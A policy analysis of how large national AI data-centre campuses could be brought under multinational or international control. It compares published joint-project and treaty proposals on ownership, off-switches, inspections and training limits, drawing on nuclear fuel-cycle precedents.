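# Converting national AI campuses to international or multinational control

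## What converting an AI campus would involve

An AI campus is a single site with one or more data centres, their power supply and the chips used to train AI models and run them for users (inference). These chips, called accelerators, are designed for AI calculations and include Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest campuses now hold several hundred thousand of them. Private companies own and run these sites under the law of the country where each site is located.

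Some proposals to limit AI would cap the size of a single site. Conversion is one way to deal with a national campus that is already above the cap. It transfers ownership or control of the campus to a joint project, which several governments own or oversee, while the site keeps operating. No government or company has yet converted an AI campus. Ownership of existing sites is already divided among many firms, and what a joint project would have to acquire depends on that division.

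### Size, and what a cap would measure

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings need not share a network.

The size of an AI campus is usually measured by its IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware. The largest site in the November ranking of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Estimates of computing capacity and cost come from Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates* (2026), and its profiles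 of two sites, *Colossus 2* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

| Campus | IT power now | IT power planned | Computing capacity now (H100 equivalents) | Estimated capital cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
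| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The group estimates that about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain. The trend toward larger sites is clearer. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest campus now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

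A facility cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing capacity or power of a single site. The choice of measure affects which campuses exceed the cap. Only New Carlisle would exceed a cap of 1 GW of IT power, while only the other two campuses would exceed a cap of 900,000 H100 equivalents, because New Carlisle gets less computing out of each megawatt. "Power" is also ambiguous, because developers often quote the power of the whole facility, including cooling, rather than IT power alone. The builders of Abilene therefore describe a 1.2 GW campus, while Epoch AI counts 824 MW.

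For a site above the cap, governments can exempt it, divide it, shrink it, remove its chips or convert it.

### The layers of a campus

Converting an AI campus would involve transferring control of several separate things: land, buildings, power supply, chips, the network that joins the chips, model weights, staff and customer contracts. These may have different owners, and at the largest sites several do. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model, even without the site. Staff can also leave, and contracts can lapse.

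Abilene is the best-documented example. According to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*, the project has a ground lease on its 900 acres from Lancium, a data-centre developer that also provides the power infrastructure. A joint venture between the developer Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, develops the buildings. Crusoe (2025) put the venture's size at $15 billion for eight buildings. JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the second phase. Oracle is the tenant and owns the chips, which OpenAI uses, but Oracle does not operate the facility. Converting the campus would therefore involve seven firms, counting the bank, in addition to any governments.

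Even the site's boundary depends on how a campus is defined. In March 2026 Crusoe announced another campus in Abilene, a 900 MW site for Microsoft. Epoch AI's projection for the OpenAI site remains 824 MW, which suggests that Epoch counts the two separately. A treaty that grouped nearby sites by developer could well count them together.

It is unclear who owns all the chips at Colossus 2, in Memphis. Epoch AI lists the owner as SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, but the financing documents suggest that a leasing company owns at least some of them. In January 2026 the asset manager Apollo (2026) announced a deal in which a fund run by Valor Equity Partners would buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GPUs, and lease it to a subsidiary of xAI for its second data centre. xAI has since merged with SpaceX. Nvidia also invested in the fund. State Street's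 summary of the terms describes a new company that buys the chips directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years, financed by $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity. The lease is "triple net", meaning that the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as the rent.

That was not the only such deal. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its sale of shares to the public, lists three equipment leases from Valor with payments of about $20.2 billion over their lives. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, and Valor's founder sits on the SpaceX board. Outside finance of this kind is spreading to other AI companies. In June, Apollo (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for a platform whose first investment will add computing capacity for Anthropic.

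xAI got electricity quickly for Colossus 2, its Memphis campus, by putting gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. An agreement that covered only the Memphis site would leave out the part of its power supply that is under Mississippi's jurisdiction.

Converting a campus would also affect its existing customers. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, and that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. The Anthropic agreements run to May 2029, but either party may end them on 90 days' notice, according to an excerpt from SpaceX's prospectus in Willison (2026). Within three months, a joint project that took over such a campus could therefore lose the income that justified the purchase, or free up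 the computing capacity for its own use.

More is also publicly known about Abilene and Colossus 2 than about most AI campuses. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, because AI companies and the firms that rent to them keep the terms secret. A joint project would have to learn who holds each layer before it could transfer anything, and for many campuses only the parties to the agreements know.

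### Multinational and international control

Discussions of joint AI projects cover two kinds of recipient, multinational and international, but writers often use these terms loosely. Multinational control is control by a limited group of states, or by their companies under a treaty. International control is control by an organisation with its own legal personality and membership open to most states. Legal personality means the organisation can own property, sign contracts and conclude agreements with governments, independently of its members.

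If three governments buy a campus through a jointly owned company, control is multinational, and the three can keep everyone else out. Control is international if an agency that nearly any state may join holds the campus, and a new member then gains a say in a site it did not pay for. The published designs for joint projects include both kinds. A site agreement, the treaty between the joint project and the host state that sets the site's legal status, would be useful in either case because the campus is still on the host state's territory.

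### Four things that "control" can mean

A statement that several states "control" a campus may refer to any of four things: title (legal ownership), votes in the body that governs the site, physical possession, or a technical veto. Physical possession belongs to whoever has the guards, technicians or police on the ground. A technical veto is the ability to stop the chips from working, or to withhold something they need to work. Commercial cases show that different parties can quite easily hold these different forms of control.

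The Valor vehicle bought the equipment at Colossus 2 and leased it to xAI. The vehicle is entitled to rent, and presumably to the hardware if xAI stops paying, but it does not decide what the chips compute. A joint project that bought out the vehicle and left the lease unchanged would have the same rights, and xAI would still control how the chips are used.

A government can also own part of a company without having much say in how it is run. Chen, in *The Big AI State*, describes how the US government agreed in August 2025 to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake and took no board seats. Chen rightly notes that a government could still press a company by threatening to sell its stake. But that threat works only if management cares about the share price, and it doesn't give the government a board vote on any particular decision.

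At SpaceX, by contrast, Elon Musk, the chief executive, has a larger share of the votes than of the ownership. In January 2026 the board granted him one billion restricted shares that vest only if the company reaches set market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars, but he can already vote them. Shares of this class carry ten votes each, and SpaceX reported that Musk held 85.1% of the combined vote as of May 2026. He held roughly half of the shares, based on the share counts in the same filing and including restricted shares and options. States negotiating over a joint project could also separate votes from ownership, in either direction. For example, a host state might keep most of the votes while giving up most of the title.

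Possession matters most for the host state, where the campus stands. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there. They also argue that having the site on its territory gives a host real leverage, because it can tax the operators, inspect the site and set rules for a company that has already sunk its capital there. They suggest that a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing supply could do real harm if it could credibly take that supply offline. The host would keep this leverage after title passed to a joint project, because none of it depends on title and the host's police would still be the closest to the site.

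The technical veto is the hardest of the four to illustrate from existing campuses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates, so a model running in a local data centre falls behind once its foreign provider stops supplying them. The provider therefore keeps some control over the site, even if it neither owns nor occupies it. They also warn of the risk that a foreign provider of computing could throttle or cut access in a crisis. Losing remote access takes effect at once, while withheld updates make a model outdated over months.

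Governments could deliberately create a veto with an off-switch, which lets one or more parties stop a site's chips from working, or with multi-party approval, in which computing starts only when a set number of parties consent. In principle they could add either to a campus without changing its owner, board or guards. They could also move title, votes and guards to a joint project, but if the company that wrote the site's control software kept a veto, it could still stop the machines even though the transfer looked complete on paper.

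### An example campus

A hypothetical campus helps distinguish these pieces. It has 1 GW of IT power, slightly less than New Carlisle has now. A developer owns the land and buildings, and a financing vehicle modelled on the Valor one owns the chips. One AI company leases everything and is also the operator, the organisation whose staff run the site day to day.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI campus at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of that, about two thirds, and the facility, land and utility works for the other $12 billion.

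| What the campus consists of | Who holds it before conversion | Estimated cost when new |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings, utility works | Developer | $12 billion |
| Servers with their chips, network | Financing vehicle | $26 billion |
| Model weights, staff, customer contracts | AI company | Not in the estimate |

Each of the last two buildings at Abilene added about 50,400 Nvidia B300 chips and 103 MW. At that ratio of chips to power, the example campus would hold roughly 490,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Its total power, including cooling, would be 1.2 to 1.4 GW on Epoch AI's default assumptions. If the vehicle borrowed in the same proportion as Valor's, its $26 billion would be about $17 billion of debt and $9 billion of equity, and the lenders would have a say in any sale.

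The $38 billion figure is uncertain. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, so its totals for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene are not independent checks on it. The Abilene joint venture's $15 billion allows a rough check. If that sum covers no chips, as Oracle's ownership of them suggests, the facility cost about $18 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 50% more than the model's $12 billion. The $15 billion may include financing costs or generating equipment that the model leaves out, but $12 billion could still be low for a campus built in a hurry. All these figures are costs when new, and used chips would sell for a different price.

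If a joint project paid the developer and the vehicle in full and changed nothing else, it would own everything priced in the table. The AI company would still have its lease, its staff in the building, its customers and its model weights, and would pay its rent to the joint project.

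## Proposed joint projects and what each would do with existing sites

A buyout alone can leave the AI company in charge of the chips, so a joint project needs rules for what happens inside a site as well as the money to pay for it. Researchers have published several designs for such projects. Most deal with who may train future frontier models (the most capable models) or, further ahead, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any work people can do. They give less detail on campuses that companies have already built, and for some designs the reader has to infer what would happen to these sites from the rules on members, chips and private developers.

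### Who would belong

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits equitably and stop all such development elsewhere. This ban would work only if the states with the largest campuses joined, so MAGIC would need both the United States and China.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a smaller partnership of the US government, its allies and private companies. The allies would be the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and some EU and NATO countries such as the Netherlands and France. The US government would most likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, whose main protection is that they could leave. Belfield thinks adversaries are unlikely to join.

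Belfield would include Taiwan because its factories make the most advanced chips, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China joins. MacAskill's project is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that set up a worldwide satellite network. Its founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries on which the chip industry depends (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other states, including China, could buy in later, and so could very large companies, though without votes. Open membership makes this international control on paper, but the US would hold 52% of the votes.

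*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, open to every state. Europe's largest economies, or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, could start the organization, and the author hopes the US and China would follow.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project for countries other than the US and China. The members of the project in this memo (the "Oxford blueprint") would be "bridge powers", states with real AI talent and computing but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Belfield also considers a project without the US, but calls it very much a second-best for US allies because those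 in East Asia rely on American defence.

A project's membership determines which existing sites it could convert. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene are all in the US. A project without the US would have no campus of that size to convert.

### Building new sites and leaving the old ones alone

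Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot. By the time governments agreed on one, companies would already have ordered the best chips on the market, so the members would commit in advance to buying the next generation and use it to build a new cluster in the US. If the pilot went well, they would buy the generation after that and build another cluster. On current trends, they would face that choice every one or two years. Belfield compares this with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which added its accelerators one at a time.

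Private projects come in at a later stage, which Belfield calls folding in and which involves no ban or seizure. For a set period, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. After training a model on them, the partnership could sell or transfer the chips to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries and move on to the next generation. A developer could join the partnership, stay outside and train smaller models, or build on the partnership's models. The hardware would therefore go from the joint project to private owners, the opposite of a conversion.

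An existing campus would stay with its owners and gradually fall behind. The pace would depend on the chips it already has, since the folding-in stage would not remove them. Under a cap of 900,000 H100 equivalents, Colossus 2 would be too large when the partnership opened and would remain so until its owner retired enough chips. Steering new chips would also do little if developers needed fewer of them. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers got better at spreading training over many sites.

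Belfield thinks a state takeover is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expropriation would meet strong legal and political opposition. Technology companies also make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so a government that cut them off from AI profits could damage the whole stock market. These arguments apply to nationalising entire companies, but a single campus is a much smaller purchase. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the three largest range from about $31 billion to $39 billion. Belfield's objection to the price is much weaker at that scale, though the legal objections remain if the owner refuses to sell.

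Belfield compares the allied project with private and national ones on seven criteria. The allied project ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility, even without a takeover.

Belfield's proposal relies on the chip market, but MAGIC's members would use law to impose a global moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium. Work on narrow AI, which does particular tasks, could continue. The owner of an existing campus would keep it but could not use it for frontier training. Read literally, the moratorium applies to development, so the campus could still run finished models for customers. The proposal does not address the political feasibility of a moratorium or the legislation it would need, so a government would have to work out for itself how to restrict what an owner may do with a $35 billion site.

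Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models. Half of its computing would be on US territory and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would hold off-switches.

Forethought's note leaves open whether the project would build, buy or rent its data centres, but MacAskill writes about large advance orders for chips, new power plants and easier planning rules, which suggests construction. The half-and-half rule also makes it awkward to convert American campuses. If the project took over Colossus 2, it would need about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in other founding countries to balance it. In the October 2025 counts that Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than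 the US had 79,000 between them, so the balancing sites would need about fourteen times that total. The ratio is rough, because the counts leave out anything built since then and founders outside the G7, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, would add something. Even so, a project that took over one of the largest American campuses would have to build on a huge scale abroad to comply with its own treaty.

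The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves one opening for conversion, because members may contribute services or products as well as money. A government could cover part of its share with an existing campus if it first acquired the campus from its owners.

The note is inconsistent on what private developers may do. In the main proposal, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty instead allows a member to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, so the difference may be an oversight, but it would matter a great deal to a campus owner. Under the ban, the site could do frontier training only for the project. Under the draft treaty, it could stay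 private and keep its own customers, and its owner would need permission only for runs above the threshold.

### Starting from the sites that exist

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is the only design here that would build on existing campuses. The joint organisation would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing, for both training and inference, in a few secure places. It would start with the major training sites already in operation and consolidate them over time, possibly into one. Research above a certain amount of computing could take place only in facilities the organisation supervised. That threshold would fall as algorithms became more efficient, so more research would be restricted to those facilities.

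Once the situation had stabilised, states would regain control of a growing share of the chips, which they could use to run the organisation's models for approved and monitored purposes. A quota could take account of population and need, so the chips might not return to the countries that gave them up. A campus could conceivably pass to the organisation for some years and then return to national use for inference only.

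*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* deals with control of computing. It does not cover legal title or compensation, which a site owner's lawyers would ask about first. It also does not discuss a role for the companies whose sites the organisation would take over, although the author expects them to resist.

Merging sites also conflicts with a facility cap. If the organisation combined just New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, it would have about 2.9 million H100 equivalents and 2.8 GW of IT power in one place, more than Microsoft plans for Fairwater. States that wanted both a cap and this strategy would have to exempt the joint site. The exemption would be consistent with the cap's purpose of limiting what one country can do alone, but the arrangement's safety would then depend entirely on whether the states really shared control.

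A second difficulty is location. The strategy places the facilities in remote areas so that a state could destroy one as a last resort without killing many people nearby, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000. To meet this condition, the organisation would have to move the chips elsewhere and leave behind the buildings and the power connection, so the existing site would supply only hardware.

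The order of events is also a problem. The author expects Europeans to start the coalition, but the large training sites it is supposed to start from are mostly American. Until the US joined, the organisation would have to work with much smaller machines. If broad cooperation doesn't come in time, the author's second choice is a US-led democratic alliance with its own very large project, which is close to what Belfield proposes.

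The Oxford blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes pooling the computing that members already have or plan. It lists Germany's Jupiter supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, a French machine due in 2026, and five EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips each by 2027. The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member country. Members could contribute computing, money, data or staff, and would receive licences and access in proportion.

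Pooling here means joint use. The blueprint cites Franco-British work on federated learning, in which separate computing centres contribute to one training process while each keeps full control of its own equipment and data. A national centre could take part under a contract without changing its owner or staff. The partnership would need a firmer arrangement for the core facilities, and the blueprint leaves that decision to the founding members.

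The blueprint does give members a reason to convert a site that a foreign company owns. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to avoid computing that is owned by foreign companies or located on foreign soil, because an owner could cut it off. An American-owned data centre in a member country would fail the ownership test. Members could fix that by buying it, but the blueprint calls for more investment in their own infrastructure and does not propose buyouts.

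None of the sites in the blueprint is likely to exceed a cap aimed at the largest campuses. At the example campus's ratio, 100,000 new chips would amount to roughly 245,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter of Abilene's capacity. All five gigafactories together would have about as many chips as the 1 GW example campus. The blueprint argues that clever methods can make up for some of the difference, citing China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Its forecast that the leading cluster's hardware would cost $20.6 billion in 2028 now looks too low. If two thirds of New Carlisle's estimated cost is hardware, as in Epoch AI's model, that campus already holds about $26 billion worth.

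Private developers would not lose out under the blueprint, because they would get cheap, guaranteed access to the joint models and could concentrate on adapting them and building applications.

### European plans and the CERN label

"CERN for AI" has become the usual name in Europe for projects of this kind, but people use it for quite different things. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in the announcement of a debate, GCSP's *CERN for AI*, asked whether the goal is a centralised facility, a distributed network or a way of funding cooperation. A centralised facility could involve converting an existing site. A network could leave every site with its owner, and a fund need not own any computing.

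The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that has worked out the idea in most detail, wants new hardware. Its *CERN for AI* proposes one hub for staff and between one and five separate computing hubs. Non-EU countries with similar views could take part, as could private funders after screening. According to its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the project would probably have to acquire about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

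The European Commission has compared its gigafactories to CERN. AIwire (2025) quotes the plan as inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN". Holger Hoos, who also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, and Morten Irgens object to this kind of borrowing. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for a single centre with long-term public money and warn against diluting or repackaging the concept. Their centre would also be new.

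Two official European efforts took shape in 2026. The first is the Frontier AI Initiative, a non-profit project of France, Germany and the Commission. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Frontier AI initiative*, expected it to start in the first quarter of the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. By July, the OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) described it as an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance, a broader and vaguer aim than setting up a laboratory.

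The second project is a competition. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced money for one project to train a frontier model, together with EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states fund supercomputers. *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from Portugal's research funding agency, FCT, says the winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. EUROPA will build an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages. This is joint use of machines that several governments already pay for, with no change in ownership.

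*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests why the plans repeatedly call for new institutions. It argues that a new laboratory is politically realistic but would probably do little for safety, because it would spend its time catching up. Bringing the existing companies into one project and pausing development elsewhere would do more for safety, but the author thinks the companies' leaders would never accept it and expects even Mistral to refuse. The argument seems right about companies but is weaker for campuses, whose chips and buildings often belong to developers and financing vehicles with no stake in leading the AI race. Valor's vehicle, for example, collects rent at Colossus 2, and a joint project could pay rent or a purchase price just as xAI can.

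In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage says he thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. He gives the idea a low "policy readiness level". That rating is still fair for existing campuses.

### Chips that stay with their owners

Governments can also leave a campus in national hands and restrict what it does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (This is David Abecassis; Adrien Abecassis is the first author of the Oxford blueprint.) They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

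The US and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. Other states could join the treaty without a seat on the council.

Within 120 days, every party would have to move all its clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into facilities it had declared to the technical body. For a large campus, this would mostly mean paperwork and inspections. According to the accompanying commentary, large data centres and their chips may remain where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Each party would keep a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every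 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

The rules on training depend on its size:

| Training computation | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
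| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |

Either country's inspectors could refuse a run in the middle band or ask for changes. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

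Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited total. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one training run at the efficiency they assume, it would reach that total in about 15 minutes. Occasional inspections would be useless against a run that short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring on site. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of jobs that the operator has declared. The technical body could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth than inference, so slow connections would let a campus serve customers but physically prevent it from training a large model. This seems the hardest measure to evade at a site of this size, since an operator would have to rewire the halls in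 front of the inspectors. Where monitoring could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft is stricter about the number of sites than about who owns them. The technical body could order a party to consolidate its chips at fewer sites so that they are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. As under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, the remaining sites would be larger.

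A joint project would come only at the end of the process. The paper mentions a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, along with a record of success in making AI safe. A campus could therefore stay under national ownership, subject to inspection, for many years before anyone considered transferring it.

### Which designs convert sites

Only the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would fully convert existing campuses, placing them under joint control while they keep running, though who would hold legal title is unsettled. The Oxford blueprint would have members share existing machines and build more. Belfield's partnership and the European laboratory plans would build new computing capacity. Intelsat for AGI probably would too, though a member could contribute an existing campus. MAGIC would set up a new laboratory and stop everyone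 else from doing frontier work.

The treaty draft would not convert any campuses, but it would give a foreign government more say over a campus than some of the joint projects would. For example, China could refuse a training run at a privately owned site in Tennessee. Under Belfield's partnership, Japan or the UK could help pay for a cluster without having an explicit right to decide what is trained on it.

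| Design | Members | Who holds the computing | Existing sites | Private developers | Converts or builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | States that join a global moratorium | One joint institution for advanced AI | Lose the right to develop advanced AI | Narrow AI only | New laboratory |
| Belfield's partnership | US and allies | The partnership, which later passes older chips on | Stay private, with later access to new chips | Join, train smaller models or build on joint ones | Builds |
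| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding states; others can buy in | The project, half in the US; title unspecified | Unspecified; members may contribute in kind | Contracts; other frontier training banned or subject to approval | Probably builds |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Open to all states | Joint organisation has control; title unspecified | Starting point, then merged | Large-scale research only under supervision | Converts |
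| Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint | Bridge powers, without the US and China | Members, plus a few core facilities | Members pool their use | No new limits; access to joint models | Shares use and builds |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | EU and like-minded states | One to five new hubs | New hubs alongside them | May co-fund and build on the research | Builds |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | US and China lead; open to other states | Present owners | Stay in place under inspection | Existing models and limited training | Neither |

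## Deciding whether to convert a campus, dismantle it or inspect it in national hands

A government with a campus above the cap could convert it by handing it to a joint project. It could instead dismantle the site by removing the chips and either destroying them or spreading them over smaller sites. Or it could leave the campus with its present owners and let foreign inspectors monitor what the chips do. Conversion is the most complicated of the three options, so its supporters need to show what it would add over the other two.

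The case for conversion rests on four claims. The computing capacity is worth keeping. Involving several countries in staffing and votes makes misuse harder to hide. A few large sites are easier to watch than many small ones. Part-ownership gives other states a reason to accept limits on their own AI. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, examined similar claims about nuclear plants two decades ago, and their findings were mixed.

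### How the IAEA's experts assessed conversion

Two kinds of plant that serve nuclear power can also produce material for bombs. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel. In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an expert group to consider whether countries could run such plants together. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), covers guaranteeing supply without shared ownership, converting existing national plants, and building new joint ones.

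The group compared each option with a national plant under existing safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and material accounting. It listed advantages and disadvantages but did not rank the options, and its members did not all agree that joint plants were desirable or feasible. Its lists for conversion look like this:

| Effect of converting a national plant | Enrichment | Reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
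| No new plant to build | Advantage | Advantage |
| International management makes weapons use harder | Advantage | Advantage |
| Partners pool expertise and resources | Advantage | Advantage |
| Safeguards reach plants that had none | Advantage | Disadvantage, because of the work of fitting them |
| Spread of know-how | On both lists | Disadvantage |
| Existing owners have property rights | Disadvantage | Disadvantage |
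| International management is difficult | Disadvantage | Disadvantage |
| Supply guarantees need several plants in politically diverse countries | Disadvantage | Disadvantage |
| Plutonium or waste returns to customers, and transport may increase | Not listed | Disadvantage |

Know-how probably appears on both lists for enrichment because its spread depends on how much the partners get to see. The group expected a converted enrichment plant to follow the model of Eurodif, a French plant whose foreign partners paid for a share of the output without access to the technology. That arrangement keeps know-how from spreading. But the group also thought that the risk of someone secretly diverting material falls as a multinational team gets more involved in running the plant, "provided that there is no collusion". The partners can't fully protect the know-how and also get the full benefit of a multinational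 team, because foreign engineers who know enough to notice misuse can also copy some of what they see.

The group's best argument for foreign staff concerns breakout, in which the host state takes the plant for its own use. Foreign staff could not physically prevent this, but the host would have to expel them. Expelling them would alienate its partners, perhaps lead to retaliation, and, the group hoped, alert other states in the three months they would need to respond. A host could also agree in advance to return equipment obtained through the partnership. Bruno Pellaud, who chaired the group, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin in March 2005 that scrutiny by peers and partners was the "fundamental" non-proliferation benefit of joint plants.

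The group recommended voluntary conversion as one of five gradual steps, mainly to build confidence between states. But it saw safeguards and export controls as the main technical barriers to the spread of weapons, with joint plants as a complement. A jointly owned AI campus would likewise still need inspectors, so the cost of conversion would come on top of the cost of inspection.

The recommendation had little effect. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, reviewed twelve proposals that followed the report and found that only Russia's resembled conversion. Russia offered foreign companies up to 49% of a new International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk. Despite its name, the centre was to store and process enriched uranium, while the enrichment plant at the same site stayed wholly Russian. The owner of an AI campus could make a similar offer, for example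 by selling foreign governments shares in the buildings while keeping full ownership of the chips.

### Testing the case on AI campuses

The easiest claim to support is that the capacity is worth keeping. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, point out that computing and current AI systems have scientific, economic and military uses, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. They write for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so the argument doesn't come from the industry defending its own assets.

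The value doesn't last, however, because most of a campus's cost is in its servers and network, and Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at typically only a few years. If negotiations took three years, the joint project would get good buildings and a power connection, but many of the chips would be ageing.

Those chips would also have become more dangerous as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the same campus could train a model that would initially have needed 27 times as much computation. The treaty draft restricts research into algorithms for this reason, and a joint project would need an equivalent rule or a cap that fell over time.

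Even where the capacity is clearly worth keeping, that is an argument only against dismantling. A campus under inspection keeps its capacity too.

Shared staff could add more to verification at an AI campus than at a nuclear plant. Enriched uranium leaves traces that IAEA inspectors can sample inside a plant to check whether enrichment has gone above the declared level. A training run leaves no such residue, so it helps to have people in the building during the run.

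Whether foreign staff and board members would notice an undeclared run depends on their jobs. An engineer who schedules computing jobs or maintains the network would probably notice one that used several hundred thousand chips. A board member would see only what the operator put in the board papers, so partners could use their votes to refuse a proposed run but might never learn of one that wasn't proposed.

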